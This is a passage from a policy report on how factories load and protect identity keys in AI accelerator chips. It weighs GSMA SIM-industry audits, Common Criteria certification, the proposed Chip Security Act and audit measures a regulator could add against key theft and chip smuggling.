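The first entry comes from GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate ASE Inc. Kaohsiung* (2024), and the last two come from BSI site certificates (2025 and 2024, respectively). Amkor's T1 plant also had a SAS-UP certificate, GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Amkor Technology Taiwan Ltd. T1* (2023), which ran to April 2025. By December 2026, all the SAS-UP dates in the table had passed, so anyone relying on these plants would need to check GSMA's live list for renewals.

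None of these certificates shows whether AI accelerators pass through the same buildings. ASE's certificate covers production in Building K7 and data hosting in K11 and K24, but not the rest of its Kaohsiung complex. I-Connect007's *ASE, WUS Announce Strategic Collaboration to Build Advanced AI Packaging Hub* reports plans for a new facility in Kaohsiung. ASE's certificate would not cover that facility.

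SAS-UP would not cover an accelerator's identity key, even in a certified building, because GSMA defines personalization in FS.18 (version 9.1, 2023) as encoding a device meant to act as a UICC or eUICC. The auditors would have no reason to examine a tester used only for accelerators, including one next to a tester they had approved.

The Common Criteria certificate for Amkor's Taiwanese sites is more adaptable. It shows that the sites meet ALC_DVS.2 and covers wafers and chips in general, so a laboratory evaluating an accelerator could probably reuse some of the results. But its list of services doesn't include joining a large processor to stacks of memory, so the laboratory would still have to visit the site that does this.

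Certified plants have guards, secure rooms, trained staff and experience with audits. This is a good reason for a company choosing where to write accelerator keys to start with one of them.

### Which controls would work

Many SAS and MSSR controls would need little or no change. The SAS entries below refer to FS.18 version 9.1 (2023), and the MSSR entries to version 3.1 (2023).

| Existing control | For accelerators | Reason or change needed |
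| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure rooms, cameras and staff screening (SAS and MSSR) | Carries over | Testers and signing servers need the same protection as SIM equipment |
| Key ceremonies, HSMs and dual control (SAS) | Carries over | The provisioner key does the same job as an EUM key |
| Prevention of duplicates (SAS) | Carries over | The maker can also search all its public keys for repeats |
| Encryption and deletion of key files (SAS) | Carries over if keys come from outside the chip | A chip that makes its own key leaves no such file |
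| Network security and patching (SAS and MSSR) | Needs change | The maker may run equipment in a contractor's plant, so they must agree who patches it and reads the logs |
| Control of stock (SAS and MSSR) | Needs change | The site should track each chip by its electronic identity |
| Destruction of rejects (SAS) | Needs change | Staff should erase the secrets first, then destroy the part of the chip that held them |
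| Tests of the random number generator (SAS) | Needs change | Each chip may have its own generator |
| Secret output files for operators (SAS) | No counterpart | A verifier needs only the public key |
| An outside issuer that requires a site audit (GSMA) | No counterpart | NVIDIA runs its own root |
| Control of test tokens and debug keys | No close counterpart in SAS | Auditors would need new requirements |

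Tracking individual accelerators should be easier than tracking SIMs. An accelerator can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a factory already has good reason to know where each one is. But makers often turn off a chip's faulty sections and sell it as a cheaper model, so the records need more categories than good chips and rejects. If they don't show that change, a regulator could mistake a weaker chip for a stronger one.

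GSMA's guideline of cutting a chip to half its size suits a tiny SIM but would be inadequate for an AI accelerator. The H100's chip is nearly 3 cm across, so a piece half that wide could easily contain the whole fuse block.

The lack of an outside certificate issuer is a larger gap. An eUICC maker needs an SAS audit to get its certificate, but NVIDIA signs its own root certificate and can certify chips from any factory it chooses. An audit scheme for accelerators would therefore need another means of enforcement, such as a law or a condition of purchase.

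### When the chip generates its own key

If a chip generates its own key, there is no key file to steal, but the site still has to prove that the chip generated the key and that only genuine chips received certificates.

The key's origin is harder to check than it was in Estonia. There, patterns in the RSA keys revealed where they were generated, and the chips' slow key generation could have given auditors another clue. NVIDIA uses elliptic-curve keys, which have no such patterns and which a chip can generate in a fraction of a second. Auditors would need a recording of the tester's commands and evidence from the design that the chip refuses a key or seed from outside.

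A search for repeated public keys would still reveal a very poor random number generator. But if the generator had only 48 bits of unpredictability, a search of a million chips would almost certainly find no repeats, even though a well-equipped thief could try every possible key. Product certification therefore has to include a test of the generator's design.

#### Enrolment and signing

During enrolment, the factory tells the signing server that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. An employee could generate a key pair on a laptop and insert the public key into a tester's requests. If the server accepts everything the tester sends, the employee gets a valid certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, even though no private key has leaked and the signing key is still in its HSM.

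In Caliptra, the secret code attached to each request should prevent this. But CHIPS Alliance doesn't specify in its guide how the chip and the HSM come to share the key used to generate the code. If every chip of one design has the same key, anyone who extracts it from a single chip can attach valid codes to false requests. The site would then depend on its tester network and its logs. Auditors should ask how many certificates the site signed in a given week and match each certificate to a chip on the production line, since the number of certificates and the number of chips can agree by accident.

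A cloud company that orders its own chips can collect the requests and sign them when the chips arrive, instead of having them signed at the factory. This keeps the signing key out of the contractor's plant, but the list of requests has to travel with the shipment, and someone could add to it on the way.

#### The list of genuine chips

A certificate shows that an authorized signer approved a public key, but not that the chip was finished and sold. To show that, the maker needs a list of the chips it has shipped, with the public key of each one. A list of serial numbers alone would be weak, because a thief with the signing key could issue a second certificate for an existing serial number with a different public key.

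The list should come from shipping records instead of the signing server. If the server added an entry whenever it signed a certificate, every false certificate would appear on the list too. NVIDIA already offers its certificates through a public web service, which is a starting point. With a full set of certificates, outsiders could also search for duplicates, as Parsovs did in Estonia.

#### Rejects and debug access

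An accelerator that fails because its computing cores or memory are faulty is useless for AI, but it can still prove that it is a genuine chip if its security processor works. Caliptra has a scrap state that erases all the secrets in the fuses, and a tester can put a chip into this state at any time without a token. The site should scrap every reject this way, then try to read its identity to check that the erasure worked. A chip that won't start can't erase itself, so staff have to physically destroy its fuse block.

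Engineers may want to keep some rejected chips to find out why they failed. Caliptra has a state for returned chips that opens almost all test access. Auditors should check that the site erases a chip's identity before putting it in this state, because an engineer's bench is likely to have weaker security than the production line.

Debug access is also a risk in chips that pass every test. If a chip leaves the factory in its manufacturing state by mistake, someone with the right token might be able to unlock it. An auditor can check for this by reading the state of a few chips from the packing area. Once a Caliptra chip is in its production state, unlocking it for debugging requires a signature from the maker, and there are up to eight levels of access. The maker should protect that signing key about as well as its certificate signing key. A well-designed chip also blocks access to its secrets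 before it allows debugging, but a product laboratory has to confirm that.

According to Nertney, NVIDIA disables the H100's main test port while the chip is in confidential mode. In NVIDIA's patents, which Gu and colleagues summarize, only one security processor can access the identity key. It isn't clear from either account what the test port can reach when confidential mode is off.

#### Adding a second secret later

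Caliptra also has fuses that the owner can program with extra random data after delivery. A thief who copied the seed at the factory couldn't calculate keys that also depend on this data. Programming these fuses resembles the second step of two-step personalization, since the final identity doesn't exist until the chip has left the first factory.

This works well for a data center that doubts the factory. It is less helpful to a regulator that doubts the data center, because the data center would report the new public key. The regulator would need either a trusted person present or proof, signed with the original identity key, that the new key was in the same chip. Relying on the signed proof would again require trusting the factory.

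### How many false identities each failure produces

The following example uses invented numbers. A maker ships one million accelerators a year. It writes identities into 1,030,000 chips, and 30,000 of them later fail a test. The site can't account for one reject in every thousand, so 30 are missing, and the security processor still works in 20 of those.

This failure can be compared with three others. In the first, the maker generates keys outside the chip, and someone copies a file of 5,000 keys. In the second, an employee sends the HSM ten false requests a second for an hour. In the third, a thief copies the signing key and uses it on ordinary computers that can make 1,000 identities a second.

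| Failure | False identities if the regulator checks only certificates | If it also checks a list of shipped chips and their public keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 missing rejects | 20 | 0 |
| One copied file of private keys | 5,000 | About 4,850 |
| One hour of false requests to the HSM | 36,000 | 0, unless the employee can also change the list |
| Copied signing key | A million in about 17 minutes, with no upper limit | 0, unless the thief can also change the list |

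If the regulator checks only certificates, the signing key is by far the most valuable thing to steal. Rejected chips that go missing matter much less, because each gives a thief only one identity, which can't easily be used in two places at once. Spending heavily on shredders would make little sense if the signing server were poorly protected.

If the list is reliable, a copied key file becomes the worst of the four failures, because the stolen keys belong to real accelerators and so match the list. An owner could move an accelerator to a secret site and use its copied key to make it appear to still be in the declared data center. Neither the certificate nor the list would reveal this. Generating keys inside the chip removes the file, so a maker has good reason to do this as well as keep a reliable list.

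The site would probably notice the hour of false requests, because the HSM would have signed about 3.5% more certificates than there were chips. An employee who added three false requests a day would get almost 1,100 certificates in a year, or about 0.1% of the total. Tester faults could easily cause that many repeated signatures, so the site would notice the false requests only if it matched every signature to a chip.

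Recovery also differs. The verification software that Gu and colleagues describe checks with NVIDIA's server whether any certificate in a chip's chain has been revoked, including the chip's own. NVIDIA could therefore revoke the certificates of 30 missing rejects without affecting anyone else, whereas GSMA's policy has no such provision for eUICCs. A data center that checks offline might not receive the update for some time.

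If a signing key were stolen, the maker would have to revoke that key's certificate, on which up to a million genuine accelerators would depend. It might avoid replacing the accelerators by signing new certificates for their existing public keys and distributing them online. But it would first need a list of those keys that the thief could not have altered, or it might recertify the thief's fake chips too.

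## Deciding whether a regulator can rely on a site certificate

How closely a regulator needs to look at a factory depends on how the regulator will use the keys the factory loads. It might use them to enforce export licenses, check where accelerators are, or keep a register of accelerators.

An export license lets a named buyer receive a set number of chips of a given model. Customs officers can check the boxes and papers when the shipment leaves, so the chip's key adds little. The key is more useful if an inspector later visits the buyer's data center and must tell a real accelerator from an empty board with a copied serial number. The inspector can have the device sign a random number and then run a demanding calculation. Someone with a copied key could produce the signature, but would still need comparable hardware to complete the calculation.

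Location checks over a network depend much more on the key, because nobody sees the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes one method. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 3 ms, the reply can't have come from more than about 300 km away. But if the chip is in Shenzhen and a computer in Singapore has a copy of its key, that computer can reply in time and the chip will appear to be near Singapore.

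A register lists each chip with its owner and location. If it also includes public keys, forged identities fail verification and the worst leak is a file of real chips' private keys, as with the list of shipped chips.

### The Chip Security Act

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on AI chips sent abroad. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3. Scott had not signaled his support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The final text had not yet come out.

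Two other bills would go into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. A ban would probably make smuggling more profitable and a false identity more valuable. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that China has objected to all three bills.

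In June, Bill Huizenga, a congressman from Michigan, offered a detailed version of the chip security measure as an amendment to the House defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to tell Congress which security mechanisms it plans to require, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force, though the final text may differ. If the bill became law on December 20, 2026, the report to Congress would be due in mid-July 2027.

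Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different countries and companies. Its options include periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by ping, as in the IAPS paper. An earlier version of the bill, which a House committee passed in March, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment requires it only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so the 210-day report would largely determine how strict the rules are.

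These three mechanisms all begin after the chip has left the factory. Several other provisions in Huizenga's text would affect what a regulator could do about the factory itself:

- Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current user, and could require anyone involved in design or manufacture to supply the information this needs. A list of shipped public keys would fit that power well. An audit report on a key ceremony room would be harder to justify.
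- The text does not direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to a company that only fabricates chips. NVIDIA would be covered as the designer, but a contractor that loads NVIDIA's keys might not be.
- It does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The checks would therefore probably use keys that are already in the chips.
- Two years after the law takes effect, Commerce would have to start estimating what it costs to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. A bribe for a file of keys might be one of the cheapest ways, so this would be a natural place to consider factory security.

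Accreditation is less useful for chips that already contain keys. An audit in 2027 can show how a site handles keys that year, but not who kept copies of the keys put into H100s in 2023, though old logs and interviews might help a little. For those older chips, a regulator has to accept the manufacturer's word or rely on other evidence, such as visits to the data center.

The industry's view of the bill has been unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him they could do it. Foster said the staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions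 about it.

On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that NVIDIA will also keep checking products at customers' sites. Commerce's new rules, issued the same month, require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

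EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays. The software is open source, so someone with a copied key could study which data it uses and perhaps imitate that data.

Research groups had proposed similar uses of accelerator identities before the Chip Security Act. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that leading AI chips already have many of the features needed to enforce rules on the chip, but that these features need to be more secure. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) examined licenses that a chip would need to keep working. These proposals concentrate on the chip and its software. They all depend on secret keys, but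 accrediting the sites that create and protect those keys is not among their main recommendations or those of the bill's supporters, so the argument for accreditation has to be borrowed from the SIM industry.

### The case for accepting a certificate

Commerce has little reason to hire its own factory auditors if competent ones already exist. GSMA's auditors know how to question a key manager, read an HSM log and follow a batch through a packaging plant. Some have already done this at plants in Taiwan and South Korea that handle chips for other companies. A site that loses its certificate may lose orders, which gives it a reason to keep its controls working after the auditors leave.

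A regulator could therefore accept a certificate instead of visiting the site, provided that:

- the audit covers the people most likely to cheat
- the auditors are independent
- the regulator would hear about a failure
- somebody would answer for a false statement

SIM operators can be fairly comfortable on most of these points. A regulator of AI chips has more reason to worry.

### When the suspect is the manufacturer or its government

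GSMA designed SAS-UP to protect mobile operators, who want strict audits because they lose money if their keys leak. With accelerators, the buyer may be the party the regulator is worried about. A data center operator that wants to hide where its chips are would benefit if keys leaked from the factory, and would have no reason to object if the audits became lax.

GSMA's scheme deals mainly with threats from outsiders and dishonest staff, and it assumes that managers want to catch them. The site is responsible for telling auditors about every area where it may create, store or process sensitive assets, and the auditors can ask it to show that it does not use other areas for this. A dishonest company could keep copies of the keys in a building it had not disclosed, and two auditors with four days would have little chance of finding them.

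An accelerator maker that wanted to sell to a prohibited buyer could do so more easily by selling through a middleman and asking no questions than by forging identities. A more likely problem is that managers don't look very hard for copied keys, because if they discover that an employee has copied 5,000 of them, they may have to tell regulators, revoke certificates and explain the matter to customers. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with its chips into China. That doesn't implicate the factories, but it means there are buyers for a false identity.

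A government could also order a company to hand over its keys and forbid it to tell anyone. GSMA's auditors can't be expected to find what the company is legally bound to conceal. Which government matters depends on the regulator. American officials might worry about Chinese intelligence recruiting staff at a packaging plant in Taiwan. A European regulator might remember Gemalto and worry about the NSA, and a Chinese regulator would hardly accept an assurance from American auditors about an American company.

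The best defense against a government order is a chip that generates its own key and never releases it, because the manufacturer then has no private key to hand over. A product laboratory would need to confirm that the chip works this way, and the government could still try to get the signing key. Two states that distrust each other could also send inspectors to witness the signing together. The existing audits remain useful against ordinary thieves, and a regulator shouldn't dismiss them because they fail against a government. An employee who sells keys is probably a more common danger than a secret government order.

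### Payment and independence

The audited company pays for its own SAS audit. In many industries this gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a strict auditor may lose the client. SAS weakens that incentive because GSMA, not the site, chooses the audit companies. GSMA also invites mobile operators that sell nothing within the scope of SAS to help judge the audit companies' bids. Failing a site doesn't obviously cost the auditors money either, because they may be paid for a second visit.

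An auditing company may, however, have advised the same site on security. Under GSMA's method, GSMA should be told before the audit, and the auditors should not be the people who gave the advice. The auditors would still work for a company that earned money from the site, and might have to criticize their colleagues' advice. A regulator could reasonably insist on a gap of several years between advising a site and auditing it.

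Pairing auditors from different companies helps because each can notice if the other is too friendly with the site. It helps less when both companies have accepted the same weak practice at many sites, because neither is likely to reject it at the next one. GSMA sometimes sends an observing auditor to keep standards consistent, but that person also comes from within SAS. The appeal process is of limited use to a regulator because only the audited site can appeal, and nobody can appeal on the ground that the auditors were too generous.

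Auditors of accelerator sites would find it harder to stay independent, because a new scheme might have only a few makers and their contractors as clients. SIM auditors deal with many manufacturers, so no single one is likely to dominate their income. Even if the regulator chose the accelerator auditors, it should probably pay them from a levy on all makers, so that the auditors didn't depend too heavily on any one company's fees.

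### Secret reports and disclaimers

A regulator with only the certificate wouldn't know which controls barely passed. The site decides whether customers see the audit report, and it could require a confidentiality agreement first.

In principle, a regulator can easily gain access to audit reports by making it a condition of accepting the certificate. GSMA already passes some reports to other SAS auditors for training and quality control, so people outside the site and the audit team already read some of them. But staff may be less open with auditors if an admission could lead to an investigation, and a report that describes weak doors and alarms could help a burglar. The regulator would need to protect the reports at least as well as the site does.

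Monty UK Global's 2027 certificate states only that the site met the standard during the audit and showed "ability and intent to sustain compliance". Like Kigen's certificate, it excludes liability for security failures.

Disclaimers of this kind are normal, and no auditor could guarantee that a site will never be robbed. An auditor liable for the full loss might refuse the work or charge far more. Damages would also be a poor remedy for a regulator, because a payment from an audit company would not recover, say, 5,000 accelerators that had already reached a military laboratory.

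A regulator needs penalties for lying more than it needs compensation. Under the June amendment, a company that broke a reporting rule would violate the Export Control Reform Act and could face export penalties. That could give managers a stronger reason to tell the truth than a private certificate does. A contractor in another country might be harder to punish, unless the accelerator maker also remained responsible for what the contractor did.

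NVIDIA already publishes evidence of other outside checks, including customs programs for cargo security in India and the United States (*Security and Compliance*). These programs are relevant to the theft of a pallet of accelerators, but a regulator couldn't learn from a customs certificate who could read a key on the tester.

### Four ways to require an audit

A regulator could accept SAS certificates, require certification under EUCC, run its own scheme or leave the audits to buyers. The table's cost and speed entries are rough judgments, since nobody has yet tried any of these options for accelerator keys.

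| Route | Cost | Speed | Access to foreign sites | Who can suspend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept SAS certificates | Tens of thousands of euros a year for a typical site | Months, if GSMA agrees to include accelerators | Good, since auditors already visit plants in Asia | GSMA |
| Require certification under EUCC | High, because a laboratory also tests the chip | Probably a year or more for a new design | Good, through laboratories that already visit Asian sites | European certification bodies and authorities |
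| Run a government scheme | Highest for the taxpayer | Probably years, if it starts from nothing | Needs consent from the site and perhaps its government | The regulator |
| Have buyers impose audits | Low for the regulator | Weeks or months | As good as the contract | Nobody, though a buyer can stop ordering |

Starting with SAS would be cheapest, but its rules would have to change to cover accelerators. GSMA considers exceptional applications case by case, and the group that maintains the SAS documents meets every year to review them, with extra meetings for urgent problems. The group could add accelerator keys fairly quickly if its members wanted to, but they are mostly interested in phones and might not want their scheme drawn into a dispute between the United States and China.

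Certification under EUCC would give the regulator more evidence. A laboratory could test whether the chip's random number generator works and whether someone could extract the key, then audit the sites involved before delivery. In addition to ENISA's minimum site requirements, the security target could include rules for the keys that sign chip identities. But accelerator makers release new designs about once a year, so a certificate might arrive after most of the chips have been sold, when it would be little help. A maker could reduce the delay by certifying one security block and using it unchanged in several generations.

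Buyers could act sooner than any government. A few large cloud companies buy many accelerators, and they need the chips' identities to be genuine because their own customers use them to check that data is safe. Any of these companies could require an audit in its next contract. When accelerators are scarce, however, a threat to buy elsewhere may not persuade the manufacturer. This route also fails if the buyer is hiding chips, because a smuggler won't demand a stricter audit.

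#### The Pentagon's trusted suppliers

A government scheme would give the regulator the most control, and the US Defense Department has run one. It set up a trusted foundry program with IBM in the early 2000s so that it could buy sensitive chips without fear of tampering or design theft. The program later expanded to dozens of suppliers. The department's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits companies for particular steps, including design, fabrication, packaging and testing. The department requires accredited suppliers for certain custom chips in important military systems, but that rule would not normally cover an ordinary commercial accelerator.

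The program shows that a government can accredit nearly every step of making a chip. It is hard to say whether this has prevented any tampering, because both successful and failed attacks would probably be secret. Its supply problems are better known. Military orders are small compared with commercial ones, so the companies with the newest technology had little reason to accept special rules. In 2015, IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that the Defense Department's future access to trusted advanced chips was uncertain. From about 2020, defense officials began to favor evidence about the chip itself instead of relying on trusted plants alone.

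An accelerator scheme would have more bargaining power, since a maker can't legally export controlled chips without the government's permission. But it would face the same problem if it required American plants with security-cleared staff, because most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan. Moving only the signing would be more practical. Chips could generate their keys in Taiwan and send out certificate requests, which a small accredited site in the United States could sign. The regulator would still need to know that the requests came from real chips, so someone would have to audit the testers in Taiwan.

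The cost of inspectors might be modest if the scheme dealt only with keys. If a regulator employed ten inspectors at $250,000 a year each, including travel and office costs, and they covered sites that made a million accelerators a year, they would cost $2.50 per accelerator. Hiring and training them would be harder than paying for them, because few people understand both HSMs and chip testing.

A mixture of these routes looks better than any one of them. The regulator could require an audit, write its own short list of requirements for keys, and accept SAS or Common Criteria evidence for doors, guards and staff. Its own inspectors could then focus on the testers and signing servers. This would use existing auditors without leaving GSMA or a European agency to judge compliance with an American export rule.

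### What the regulator would have to add

Access to audit reports should come first, because it needs no new technology. The auditors should send the full report directly to the regulator on the day they give it to the company, along with reports on any supporting sites. The regulator could also ask to attend the audit. GSMA already lets one observer accompany the auditors, read the report and discuss the audit with them afterwards, but the observer may not question site staff or take part in the closing meeting. A government official could start by observing under the same limits.

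#### Unannounced visits

Regular audits give a site time to hide problems. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, raises this objection to the Chip Security Act's audits of data centers. The Act requires these audits to be "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so someone could move chips or bring back missing ones before the inspectors arrive. The same objection applies to key-loading sites.

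Suppose staff skip dual control on one working day in five, and an inspector visiting on such a day would notice. If inspectors come without warning on two random working days a year, they have a 36% chance of seeing the violation within a year and a 59% chance within two. With notice, the chance may be close to zero. Short unannounced visits are therefore more useful than their length suggests, although inspectors would still need records and footage to detect rarer violations.

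Surprise inspections are difficult at foreign sites because inspectors may need visas and a packaging company has to protect its other customers' secrets. The regulator could use inspectors who live in the country and agree with the site in advance which rooms they may enter. A reasonable maximum might be 24 hours' notice, with access to current logs as soon as the site receives the notice.

#### Notice of incidents

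The June amendment would let Commerce require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. By then, a stolen key may have been in use for months, so the site should also report any suspected copying of a private key, misuse of a signing key or unexplained certificate to the regulator. It should do so within, say, 72 hours of discovery, even if the investigation has only started.

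Contractors should report incidents to the regulator as well as to the accelerator maker. Otherwise the maker could decide that an incident was unimportant and the regulator would never know. To keep the regulator from receiving too many reports of routine faults, such as jammed testers and mistyped passwords, the rule should cover only events that could create a false identity.

#### Revoking a signing certificate

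If someone steals a signing key, the regulator needs a way to stop accepting identities signed with it. The regulator could order the manufacturer to revoke the key's certificate, but that might interrupt services for honest customers whose software checks for revocation. People might also argue about whether the order was a kill switch, which Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require.

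The regulator could instead keep its own list of certificates it no longer accepts. An accelerator whose certificate is on the list would still work, but its owner could no longer use its signature to satisfy a location check. Inspectors might have to visit the data center until the manufacturer issued a new certificate. Visits are slower and more expensive than a ping, so the regulator should decide beforehand which data centers it would visit first.

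#### A public log of identities

A manufacturer could record every identity certificate in a log that outsiders can check. Web browsers already use logs of this type for website certificates. The log calculates a digest, or short fingerprint, of each entry. It then calculates a new digest from each pair of digests and repeats this until only one is left. If anyone changes or removes an old entry, the final digest changes.

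The manufacturer publishes the final digest regularly, and the regulator keeps a copy. To prove that a certificate is in a log of 1,048,576 entries, the manufacturer has to supply only 20 other digests, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A data center can therefore check its own chips without downloading the whole log.

The log would make it harder to sign certificates secretly, since verifiers could reject any certificate that wasn't in it. It wouldn't stop an employee from adding a false certificate to the log, so the regulator would still need the list of shipped chips. Manufacturers may object that a public log shows competitors how many chips they make. They could delay publication or give the full log only to the regulator, but outsiders would then be less likely to notice a duplicate key.

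#### Sampling finished chips

Inspectors should also pick chips at random from the packing area. They can check each chip's production state and test access, as a site auditor would, and compare its public key with its log entry.

If 1% of chips have a fault that these tests detect, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one chip in 10,000 has it, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a badly configured tester, but it will probably miss a few deliberately altered chips. It also can't reveal a copied key, because the original chip behaves normally. Buying 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, so inspectors should test them at the factory and repackage them.
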